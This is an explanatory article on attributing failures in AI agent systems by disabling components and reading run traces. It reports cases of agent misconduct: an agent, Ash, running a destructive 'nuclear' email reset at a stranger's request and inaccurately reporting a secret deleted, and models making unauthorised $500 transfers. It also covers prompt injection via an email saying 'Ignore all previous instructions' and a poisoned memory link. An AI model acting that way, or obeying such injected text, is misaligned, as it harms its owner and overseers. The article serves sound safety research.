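# Lesion-style ablation for attributing failures in compound AI agent systems

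## Finding a fault by taking parts away

Lesion-style ablation is a method for finding which part of an AI agent system produces a failure. An investigator disables one part, runs the system again on the same tasks, and compares how often the failure occurs with and without it. Neuropsychologists have used the same reasoning since before computers existed, inferring what a region of the brain does from what people can no longer do after damage to it.

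The method applies to compound agent systems, in which one or more language models act through connected parts such as a memory, a planner, tools and an orchestrator. A component is any part that an investigator can disable or replace while the rest still runs. The scaffold is everything around the language model, including its written instructions and the rules for routing messages.

### The usual parts

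The language model reads its input and generates the next message, or the next command for another part to carry out. The memory stores information from earlier work and returns some of it to the model's input, sometimes weeks later. The planner turns a goal into a sequence of steps, and is often the same language model with a different prompt. Tools let the system act on the outside world through a web browser, a file system or an email account. Some of those actions are irreversible. Tool results usually go back into the model's input with no indication of how far to trust them. The orchestrator splits a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results.

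How to divide an agent system into parts is partly a matter of choice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six core components, including the interface between agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists four: the model, memory and context, tools and skills, and workflow. The shorter list has no separate entry for the planner. The choice matters because an ablation can only implicate parts that someone has listed.

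### A failure between the parts

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks probing and trying to break a group of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, scheduling and messaging. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, gave it a fictional password to keep secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password.

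Ash had no tool for deleting email, because the setup was incomplete. Natalie kept pressing, so Ash looked for workarounds and proposed resetting the whole email account on its own machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice. Ash ran the reset and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had wiped Ash's local mail software, which Chris had to reinstall by hand, but Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

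It is hard to identify a broken part here. The command worked as designed. The missing tool led to damage only because the agent also had unrestricted access to the machine and its model acted on a stranger's request. Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault and list five candidates: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. Blaming the framework's developers looks doubtful because, by the paper's own account, the research team chose to give the agent unrestricted access, which departed from OpenClaw's defaults. Even people who built the setup and have the full logs can therefore misattribute a failure.

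A wrong attribution can lead to a repair that leaves the fault in place. In another of their cases, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash followed them about half the time, and among other things tried to get other agents to shut down. If the owner blamed the model and paid to retrain it, the link would still be in memory and the researcher could still edit the document. The retrained model might refuse more often, but refusals had not ended the attack on the old one, because the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied.

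Chu generalises the point. If a defence reads only one layer's data and an attack places its payload only in another layer, adding the defence does not raise the detection rate above chance. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, which a poisoned memory does not quite meet because its text ends up in the model's input. The result is still useful as a warning against spending money on a defence that reads the wrong layer.

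### From brain lesions to ablation

Around 1800 the German physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed that each mental faculty has its own place in the brain, and he tried to judge how developed each one was from bumps on the skull. Pierre Flourens, in France, studied brain function more directly, by removing parts of animals' brains. Animals lost coordination and balance when he removed the cerebellum, and movement and judgment when he removed the cerebrum. His small lesions produced no specific mental deficits, so he concluded that mental functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) attributes the lack of specific deficits to instruments too crude for precise lesions.

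Gall had complained of much the same thing. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) reports his reply to Flourens that ablation lacks precision and leads to misguided conclusions. His objection was fair, although he was wrong to think the cerebellum was the organ of the reproductive drive, and Flourens was much closer in linking it to coordinated movement. Better evidence for localisation came later in the century, when Paul Broca examined a patient who understood speech and could gesture but whose only spontaneous word was "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and attributed the loss of speech to it.

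Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in the 1970s, in a tutorial on speech understanding systems. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument that although engineers build every part of such a system on purpose, they often do not know what each part contributes.

Their experiments on DETR, a neural network that finds and labels objects in photographs, support this. They set randomly chosen weights to zero in one component at a time, with 100 random selections at each level of damage. Based on the original design paper, they expected the decoder's attention layers to be the most sensitive to damage and the encoder's to be the least. But zeroing half the weights in the encoder's attention layers did the most harm, cutting the score for locating objects by 39 percentage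 points and the score for classifying them by 29. Damaging one of the decoder's two kinds of attention layer had almost no effect, and at higher levels slightly improved classification. If expectations drawn from the design paper can be this wrong about a single network, an owner's hunch about which part of an agent system leaks data deserves little weight.

As Hütten and colleagues point out, most ablation studies in machine learning have a different purpose, which is to justify a design. Researchers remove the module they have just introduced and show that the score falls. Failure attribution also removes parts of the system, but its score is a rate of harm, so a fall is an improvement.

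Lesion-style ablation relies on an inference that has hardly changed since Broca. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) puts it, if damage to a region produces a deficit in a behaviour, researchers assume that the region is involved in producing that behaviour. In some respects an agent system is easier to study this way than a brain, because an engineer can switch off one component, restore it, and repeat the test on an identical copy, while neurologists can't control where a stroke falls or how far it spreads.

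### Sources and safeguards

The measure is easiest to follow with an example, in which both the system and the figures are invented. An office assistant works for the staff of a small firm. Its memory keeps notes on clients, prices and staff preferences from one week to the next. Its planner turns a request such as "send the supplier our delivery dates" into steps. It has an email tool, which can write to any address, and a file tool, which can read, move and delete documents on a shared drive. An orchestrator passes each step to the language model or to a tool and assembles the results. Most runs go well, but in some the assistant sends confidential details to outsiders, such as a rival's price included with the delivery dates sent to the supplier. In others it deletes files without asking, such as last year's drafts when it was only asked to tidy a folder.

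The unsafe rate is the share of runs in which a defined unsafe outcome occurs. Write U(all) for the unsafe rate of the full system and U(all but *i*) for the rate after the removal of component *i*. Then:

effect of *i* = U(all) − U(all but *i*)

A component is a source of harm if the system does less harm without it (a positive effect), and a safeguard if the system does more harm without it (a negative effect). Suppose the full assistant leaks confidential details in 12 per cent of runs, but in only 3 per cent without its memory. The memory's effect is +9 percentage points, so it is a source. With the memory restored and the orchestrator swapped for a bare substitute that passes every step along unchecked, the assistant leaks in 20 per cent of runs. The orchestrator's effect is therefore −8 points, which makes it a safeguard, perhaps because it held back some emails to outside addresses.

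Each sign holds for one outcome only. The memory that feeds the leaks may also contain the note that a certain employee wants to approve every deletion, in which case it is a source for leaks and a safeguard for files. (Comparisons of two removals across two behaviours, which neuropsychologists know as double dissociations, exploit this kind of contrast.)

Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, apply a formula of the same form to stroke patients. They define the marginal importance of a brain region as the performance of any set of other intact regions with that region added, minus the performance of the set without it. The basic effect measure uses only one such set, which contains all the other components. If the language model is always kept, the assistant has five removable components and 32 possible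 combinations of them. Testing the full system and each single removal covers only six. Zavaglia and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, only the full range of combinations reveals the true contributions. Testing them all is impractical for a large system, but the standard is worth remembering when a single removal gives a clear answer.

In neurology, too, damage can sometimes help. In the Sprague effect, an injury to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and a second injury, to the superior colliculus on the opposite side, partly restores it. This doesn't mean the colliculus is defective, because it interferes with vision only in a brain that has already lost part of its cortex. Similarly, a component identified as the "source" of a failure in an agent system may not be defective itself, since the term describes only how it behaves in combination with the other components.

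### Necessary, sufficient, or worth repairing

"Which part caused it?" can mean which part is necessary for the behaviour, which part is enough to produce it, or which part is the best place for a repair, and these questions often have different answers.

Removing a component tests whether a behaviour depends on it. If the unsafe rate falls to zero without the component, the component was necessary for the behaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. If the rate falls only part of the way, as it does without the assistant's memory, the component contributes but some failures occur without it. Knowing that a component is necessary can reveal little about how the system works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with a faulty display share damage to the video card. She correctly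 concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still has no idea how the computer works.

To test whether a part is sufficient to cause a fault, investigators add it to a system that doesn't have the fault. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, explains that researchers inactivate a region to learn whether a behaviour can occur without it, and stimulate the region to learn whether its activity can drive the behaviour. In one stimulation experiment, electrically stimulating a site in one area of a monkey's auditory cortex shifted the animal's judgments towards the frequency to which that site was tuned, while stimulating another area did not. The equivalent test for the assistant is to copy the suspect memory into a fresh installation that has never leaked and see whether leaks begin. Even if they do, the memory is sufficient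 only in combination with a model to read it and a tool to send the email.

Showing that a part is necessary for a behaviour does not show that it is sufficient, or the reverse. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* concludes that a region found to be dispensable is dispensable only "given a defined set of conditions". *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* reports that researchers had hoped to find the regions both necessary and sufficient for each behaviour. Some now accept that there may be no such region, because different neural systems can produce the same behaviour. A compound AI system may likewise have no component that is both necessary and sufficient for a given behaviour.

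Ablation effects alone don't determine which repair is best. Removing the assistant's email tool stops all leaks by email, an effect of +12 points, which is larger than the memory's effect, but it would also end most of the assistant's usefulness. A better repair might be to have the orchestrator check outside addresses, even though the orchestrator is not a source of the leaks according to the figures above. For Ash, a working delete tool would have removed the reason for the reset, and a restricted shell would probably have blocked it, but neither would have kept Ash from acting on the next stranger's request.

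Chen and colleagues study agents that update their own memory, tools and workflows from experience. They observe that testing whether a harmful event was immediately blocked cannot show whether its cause was repaired. Harmful influence can remain in stored state after the block and become active again in a later session. A note that was safe in one context can also become unsafe when the system reuses it more widely. To find out whether a repair has worked, an investigator therefore has to track the stored state for some time afterwards.

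### One incident or a rate

The effect measure compares rates over many runs, but the destruction of Ash's mail software was a single event. Shapira and colleagues state that they set out to show that such vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often they lead to failure. In their study, several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded, so a real breach can occur even when the success rate is low.

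Failure rates give only limited information about the cause of a single failure. The assistant discussed earlier leaked in 12 runs out of 100 with its memory and 3 out of 100 without it. Ignoring sampling error, at most 3 of the 12 leaks would have happened anyway, so at least 9 would not have happened without the memory. The memory could have caused all 12 if it also prevented 3 others. The rates are not enough to determine the exact number or to identify which leaks the memory caused. To find out whether it caused a particular leak, an investigator has to go back to the record of that run.

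## Choosing suspects from the record of a run

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Reading a trace takes far less work than removing parts and running the system hundreds more times, so it is a sensible first step. A person or another language model reads the trace of a failed run and names the component responsible and the step at which it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. They usually call the responsible component an "agent", because most of the systems they study are teams of agents. These agents, which include orchestrators and web browsers, count as components here.

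### The decisive step

Suppose the office assistant has sent a rival's price to a supplier, and four components contributed to the leak. At step 3 of the trace, the memory returns a note containing the price. The language model copies the price into a draft at step 4, the orchestrator passes the draft on without checking it at step 5, and the email tool sends it at step 6.

Who&When, the 2025 benchmark on which much of this research builds, has a rule for choosing among them. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Write Y = 1 for a run that fails and Y = 0 for one that succeeds. To correct step *t* is to replace the action taken there with a right one and let the system carry on. Then:

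t* = min { t : Y(run) = 1 and Y(run with step *t* corrected) = 0 }

The responsible component is the one that acted at t*. For the leak, that is the memory at step 3, provided the model would not have found the price elsewhere.

The definition is counterfactual because its second condition concerns a run that never took place. A trace contains Y(run) but not Y(run with step *t* corrected). The reader has to imagine the correction and guess what the system would have done next, even though the same system may act differently on the same input. The benchmark's Who&When labels have the same weakness. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes them as expert judgment. It also relies on judgment, using a model to assess each imagined repair, whereas other researchers edit the step and resume the run.

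Which step counts as decisive also depends on how much a correction may contain. If the planner had written "never mention prices to suppliers" at step 1, the leak would probably not have happened, so on a generous reading step 1 could be called decisive.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given each component's job. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that component misses it, so they blame that component. If checking outgoing mail is the orchestrator's job, the decisive step of the leak moves from step 3 to step 5, and the suspect changes from the memory to the orchestrator. Both rules are useful, since the first tends to pick out the source of a mistake and the second tends to pick out the safeguard that failed to catch it.

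Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that handle airline and retail requests. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent) contained an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. In the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. By convention, the label for such a run is the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on three of the paper's test sets. One language model agreed with the labels in 41 per cent of a set of airline failures. When the researchers told it about the convention, agreement rose to 85 per cent, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

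Unsafe actions fit the definition better than giving up does, because sending an email or deleting a file is a definite event at a specific step.

### How often readers are right

Who&When contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In the original tests, the best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. About two thirds of the logs come from automatically generated systems and average 9 steps, while the rest come from hand-crafted systems and average 29. On these longer logs, the original step accuracy was 8.8 per cent, below the 12 per cent that Naagarajan and Streif obtained by always naming the last step.

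Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to five commercial models. The best step accuracy was 52 per cent on the short logs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39 per cent on the long ones, from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 67 per cent accuracy on the short logs and 82 per cent on the long ones. The long-log figures are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, so one log shifts them by 3.6 points and the ranking of the models on those logs means little.

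The same study examined whether small open models hold information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. Zheng and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the failing step from them. On the short logs, the probe reached 48 per cent step accuracy, compared with at best 14 per cent when they asked Qwen 7B directly. They then identified the attention heads that focus on the failing step and the heads that shape the model's answer, and steered the answer heads towards the step the other heads focused on. This raised the step accuracy of the model's answers to 30 per cent.

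Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model "knows but won't say". That may be too strong, because the probe was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and could have picked up patterns in the labelling. Position alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the best simple positional rule on the short logs, always choosing the first step, is right only 16 per cent of the time.

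Attribution also depends heavily on what the trace contains. The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with the full input to every model call. A language model with tools for searching the trace found the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. When they withheld the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher, but the loss from missing inputs is a concern for anyone who suspects a memory. If the log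 omits the retrieved notes, a reader can't see why the model mentioned a price.

Readers also miss some components more than others. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, an orchestrator directs a fixed team of specialists. Readers found the decisive step in 52 per cent of cases when it fell in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it fell in the first. Early mistakes are often bad plans or badly assigned subtasks, whose effects may not appear until much later. A reader who overlooks them will tend to blame whichever component was working when the trouble became visible. Planners and orchestrators accounted for 18 to 29 per cent of failures across the three systems.

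One way to get firmer labels is to plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts from a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step and injects an error there. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only injections that turn the success into a failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error. The labels no longer depend on anyone's opinion, because the unaltered run shows what happens without the error. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, which need not occur at a single step. Planted errors can also leave clues in the data files, and *BLADE* (2026) removes information that reveals their location before testing any method.

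Labels for natural failures are only as good as the agreement between the people who write them. The TraceElephant annotators, working independently, reached 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports 0.78 for the step on a similar scale. Models agree less; in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three models from different families gave exactly the same answer on 3 of 57 runs. Agreement also wouldn't prove a label right. The same study estimated the chance of success by continuing runs from different points, and it found no drop at 5 of the 10 human-labelled steps it examined.

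Some of the disagreement comes from requiring a single cause for each failure. Of the 143 annotated TRAIL traces that Naagarajan and Streif analysed, 81 per cent contain more than one marked error, and the average is four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead has models list several failure-inducing steps, with a reason and a better action for each. Such a list is more useful than one confident answer to an investigator who plans to remove components anyway.

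### Tracing an unsafe action to its origin

Most of these benchmarks cover failed tasks, such as a question answered incorrectly. An agent can also complete its task but do something unsafe along the way. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with 1,351 traces, of which 532 end in an unsafe action, 410 in a refusal and 409 in an ordinary action that serves the user's task. The traces come from existing security tests, in which attackers hide instructions in data that the agent reads or manipulate the agent over many turns.

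For each trace, the benchmark labels one earlier entry as the primary cause. This entry may be a user instruction, a tool result, a stored memory or the description of a skill (a reusable set of instructions for a type of task). Chen, Sun and colleagues call these entries "components", but they are pieces of text in a record, not parts an engineer can switch off. Some unsafe actions also have a labelled chain of contributing entries. In one example, an instruction in persistent memory led the agent to disclose banking records several steps later, and the tool calls in between form the "execution chain". In another, a series of messages (the "attack chain") built up a pretext before a user instruction led the agent to fetch credentials.

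A language model wrote the labels. A program checked that causes came before effects, and a model reviewed the content. Rejected labels went back for another attempt, and people reviewed the results. The ground truth is therefore an interpretation of the trace, and Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some traces allow other explanations.

They tested two automatic methods, both of which need access to the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The leave-one-out method deletes entry *i* from the record and measures how much less likely the unsafe action becomes:

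score of *i* = log p(action | record) − log p(action | record without *i*)

with both terms averaged over the tokens of the action. The incremental method reveals the record one entry at a time and measures how much each new entry raises the probability. On unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54.1 per cent of cases and the incremental method in 34.1 per cent. For ordinary actions the order reversed, with 37.2 per cent for leave-one-out and 62.1 per cent for the incremental method.

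Leave-one-out resembles an ablation, but it deletes text from a finished record and keeps everything that followed. If we delete the note with the rival's price from the assistant's record, the draft that quotes the price is still there, so the assistant remains about as likely to send it. Removing the memory from the running system would have changed the draft. Keeping the later text may partly explain why leave-one-out found 85.2 per cent of causes that came immediately before the unsafe action, but only 36.8 per cent of those further back.

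Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, go down to single sentences. They first use the incremental method to find the influential entries, then score each sentence in them by adding two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when they delete the sentence. "Hold" is the log-probability given that sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the whole record up to that entry. The term for the whole record cancels, which leaves:

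Drop + Hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | record without the sentence)

A sentence scores highly if it makes the action likely by itself and the rest of the record does not.

Qian and colleagues built eight cases to test this. In one, a user asks an assistant to read out an email, and the assistant obeys an instruction in the email to send the user's address details to an outsider. The method picked out the tool result that contained the email, and within it the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions". In a second case, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring entry was an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had paid for itself. A search for errors would have found nothing in this case, because no part of the system was broken.

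For ground truth, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was among them 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for plain leave-one-out. The figure is much higher than those on the larger benchmark, but the test is easier because requiring unanimous agreement selects the obvious sentences and the cases were built to contain a cause. The test also measures whether the method matches what people find plausible, which may not be what caused the model's action.

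### From a reading to a short list

A trace can settle some questions because it shows the order of events, the exact commands sent to each tool and, if it includes inputs, the text given to the model in each call. The most dependable conclusions a reader can draw from it are exclusions. For example, if the rival's price appears in no memory result before the draft, the memory did not supply it in that run.

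A missing trace entry is weaker evidence than a recorded one. A tool that the model never called may still have affected it, because the tool's description was part of the input. A check that should have run but did not leaves no entry. A safeguard that prevents leaks in most runs may not appear in the trace of the one run where the leak happened. A trace also cannot show whether the assistant would have leaked the price by another route, or whether two entries caused harm only in combination.

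Before blaming any component, the investigator can rule out faults in the test harness, the software that starts the agents and records them. This takes no judgment, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) did it for all 184 Who&When logs with a fixed text search. The investigator can then work backwards from the unsafe action and note every entry that supplied something the action needed, such as the price, the address or the permission to send. Each entry points to a component. A retrieved note points to the memory, a hostile instruction on a web page to the tool that fetched it, and a badly framed subtask to the planner. A user's message doesn't come from a component, so it points to whichever component decides which users to obey.

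One reading of a failed run is not enough to choose suspects. When Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, asked the same model twice about 62 failures, it chose the same step both times in only 74 per cent of them. It is better to collect several readings of several failed runs and keep every component that comes up repeatedly. Some successful runs should be included without telling the readers, because readers can find mistakes in those too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the GPT-6 models reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. If readers blame the memory as often in safe runs as in unsafe ones, their blame is weak evidence against it.

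The planner and the orchestrator belong on the list of suspects even if nobody reading the record names them, since early mistakes are the ones readers miss. Any component whose job was to catch the error belongs there too. The tool that carried out the unsafe action can usually stay off the list, since the result of removing it is known in advance.

This leaves the memory, the orchestrator and the planner as suspects in the assistant. Because the assistant has only five removable components, an investigator could just as well remove each in turn and use the readings to decide the order. A short list saves more work in a large system, especially when the investigator wants to test combinations. Narrowing twenty components to four suspects reduces the number of possible combinations from more than a million to sixteen.

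## Disabling a memory, a planner, a tool or an orchestrator

Before an investigator disables a suspect memory, orchestrator or planner, it is worth checking that the component computes something that reaches the system's output. A component called a planner can run every time and still contribute nothing, and removing it would not show what a working planner would do.

### Does the part do anything?

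Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, made this check for a whole system. They audited an open-source agent built around a language model, whose documentation lists 25 "cognitive" modules with names such as causal reasoning, theory of mind and global workspace. They asked four questions about each module:

1. What does it compute?
2. What kind of code is it: a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, a stub, or a name with nothing behind it?
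3. Does the computed value reach any output?
4. What side effects does it have?

A value counted as reaching an output only if it affected what the program did next or the content it returned. Language model agents with read-only access inspected the code and cited line numbers as evidence for each verdict.

In 18 of the 25 modules, the value never reached an output. Of the other seven, four added only decorative text or unused metadata, and two did some real computation, but the program discarded the result or replaced it with a mock success. The last did call the language model, but it also computed seven intermediate results that nothing read. None of the 25 influenced what the program did next. For example, the module that coordinates the two "hemispheres" has a broadcast function with an empty body, and the global workspace gave the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, for 200 different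 inputs. Checking which code runs would not reveal such faults, because the code does run.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues then experimented on 11 of the modules and on one module from a second system. Before collecting data, they wrote down 61 falsifiable predictions. Of these, 53 held, five failed, two held in part, and one was too ambiguous to settle. No experiment contradicted a verdict reached by reading the code. The verdicts on the other 14 modules were based only on reading the code, and nobody measured how consistent the agents' judgments were.

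Two repairs showed that the audit could distinguish a broken module from an empty one. The planner contained a real search algorithm but solved only 1 of 36 test problems, because of bugs such as comparing the accumulated cost of a plan with a limit on the number of steps. Fixing four bugs raised the success rate from 0.028 to 0.639, short of the 1.000 the researchers had predicted, and fixing a fifth raised it to 1.000. The other repair was to a controller that computed an adjustment but discarded it. Connecting the adjustment to the output cut the controller's error by 52 per cent. Both tests were favourable, because the researchers wrote the planning problems themselves and chose a task that suited the controller.

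Deleting the planner as shipped should not have changed the system's answers. An investigator who hadn't read the code might have concluded that planning was harmless, even though the system had no working planner to test. One repository can't show how common this is, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an audit of this size, with some experiments, takes only an afternoon.

A working component may also go unused on a particular task, and "a component that never executes cannot explain the result," as Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. One of Jarmak's test tasks ran for 41 turns without a call to the tool under study, so it could not help measure the tool's effect. Jarmak recommends logging how often the system used the component, what the component returned and when the result entered the model's input. Researchers must fix the rule for excluding tasks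 before they see the outcomes, because otherwise they could pick a rule that gives the result they want.

### Idle parts with side effects

The audited system's memory encoder shows the risk of deleting a component just because it looks idle. The encoder was supposed to turn text into numbers that capture its meaning. Instead, it computed a hash of the text (a fixed scrambled code), used the hash to reseed the program's random-number generator, and drew numbers from that generator. Retrieval using these numbers found the right synonym no more often than chance.

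But the rest of the program shares that generator, so every time the memory encoded something, it reset the sequence of random numbers that other modules were drawing from. In every test run, this changed another module's output from 0.3238 to 0.5356. The modules exposed to this reset include one that chooses plus or minus by a coin flip and one that picks a goal template at random.

If an investigator deleted this memory, behaviour elsewhere could change, and the investigator would wrongly attribute a function to the memory. More runs might not average out the difference, because the same text always resets the generator to the same point. The damage was limited in this system because the exposed modules had little influence, but in another agent the same generator might determine which examples go into the prompt.

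The remedy is to leave the encoder running and discard its output. If the unsafe rate changes, the output caused the change. If the rate changes only when the code is removed, the cause is a side effect of running it. In general, the safest place to disconnect a component is where the system reads its result.

### Memory

The simplest way to disable a memory is to make it return nothing. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports a careful version of this, in which the full system and a version without recall answered questions from copies of the same stored notes. However, removing the recall tool also removed its instructions. For the office assistant, these might include a safeguard such as "use a client's notes only for that client". It would be better to keep the instructions and have every search return "no notes found", a reply the model also sees in normal use.

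A disabled memory that returns nothing also shortens the agent's input, and input length alone can affect an agent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added irrelevant padding to agents' input. In preliminary runs, performance dropped markedly once the padding reached about 100,000 tokens, and it approached zero soon after. Few memory components return that much text, but a long-running agent can accumulate it.

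Replacing a memory with filler of equal length helps separate the effect of its content from the effect of having text there at all. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) copied runs at the moment when an agent first lost its working context and had to rely on its saved files. One copy kept the files, another had them blanked, and a third received files of matched length from a different task of the same type. Everything else stayed fixed. Compared with keeping the files, average success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank files and by 11.5 with the wrong ones. The wrong files recovered only 2.6 points, so most of the benefit came from having the right notes. This comparison is imperfect because notes from another task can also mislead an agent.

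*MedEvoEval* (2026), which tests simulated doctors, includes a similar control. It compares three conditions: memories relevant to the current patient, an equal number from the same frozen bank that were retrieved for mismatched cases, and no memories. This design would be wrong for the office assistant, because another client's notes are also confidential and the assistant could leak them. Its filler should be non-confidential text that looks like ordinary notes, such as the opening hours of invented firms.

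The third option is to make the memory read-only, so the assistant can still look things up but can't save anything new. This tests whether the harm enters through recent notes, as it did when a researcher got Ash to save a link to an editable "constitution". However, each attempt to save will fail, and the model may retry or report the error to the user. To avoid this, the memory can accept each note, return the usual confirmation, keep the note available until the run ends, and then discard it. Every run should start from the same copy of the memory.

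### Planner

Deleting a plan removes the planner's decisions along with everything else in the text, such as reminders and general guidance. It also shortens the input. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) controlled for the extra text by giving customer-service agents either a plan written for the task or a shuffled list of words from the company's policy, with the same word count and wrapper. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90 per cent interval 1.15 to 13.36). Shuffled words did 1.89 points better than no plan, but the interval includes zero. There is therefore no sign that the extra text itself did harm, and the gain appears to come from the plans' content.

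A jumble of policy words is an imperfect control because it matches a plan in word count but not in readability or structure, and its token count can differ. Some conversations also ended before the plan arrived, but this mattered little, since the effect was 7.50 points when Zhang and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 240 pairs in which both agents had received their text. They measured task success, and the same control would work with an unsafe rate.

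A fixed plan keeps the usual format and removes only the planner's choices for the task at hand. For the assistant, it might read "find the documents, draft the reply, check it, send it". Whoever writes the plan may include something the planner could not have known. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no full record of the information available to whoever wrote their plans. In a safety test, even the words "check it" could act as a new safeguard, so the fixed plan should contain no warnings that the planner doesn't normally give.

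The planner can also run on a different model while the rest of the system stays the same. *DCAS* (2026) compares coding agents that work with no plan, with a plan they wrote themselves, or with a plan from a stronger model. The agents with plans had two turns and those without had one, so comparing them also measures the effect of the extra turn. Comparing self-written plans with external ones avoids this problem. If the assistant stops leaking when another model writes its plans, that suggests the original plans contributed to the leaks. Continued leaks don't rule out the planner as a cause, because both models may write the same kind of careless plan.

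### Tools

A tool can be missing from the list the model sees, or it can be listed but fail when called. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *AgentAbstain*. Their benchmark pairs a task that an agent should complete with a nearly identical one that it should decline, and an agent scores only if it gets both right. When the second task lacked a necessary tool, GPT-5.1 scored 40.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7. When the tool was present but failed, GPT-5.1 scored 65.6 and Gemini 49.2. The two conditions used different tasks, so neither model's gap means much by itself. But differences in difficulty can't easily explain why one model did better with missing tools and the other with broken ones. The result of an ablation can therefore depend on whether the tool is removed or made to fail.

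A model may carry on with a task even when a tool it needs is hidden. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. A model may also find another way to do the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a condition that removes the special tools for files and searches but leaves a command line, which can do much of the same work. Similarly, Ash had no delete tool but still had a shell.

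The model may still call a tool that has been removed from the list, perhaps because another part of the prompt mentions it. In the system described in *ToolRLA* (2026), such a call returns an "unknown_tool" error with a list of valid names, so the run tests the model's response to an error message rather than to a hidden tool. Investigators can log these calls, and any substitutes the model uses, to see which treatment each run received.

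When a tool is disabled by making it return an error, models also react to the error itself. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that the reaction depends on where the message appears and on whether the failed call stays in the conversation. When a temporary fault was reported in the usual place, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, although retrying was correct. Removing the failed call from the history made Llama models much more likely to stop. A useful control is to return the same error from a harmless tool in the same task. If the assistant leaks less whenever any tool fails, a drop in leaks after disabling the suspected tool is weak evidence that the tool was responsible.

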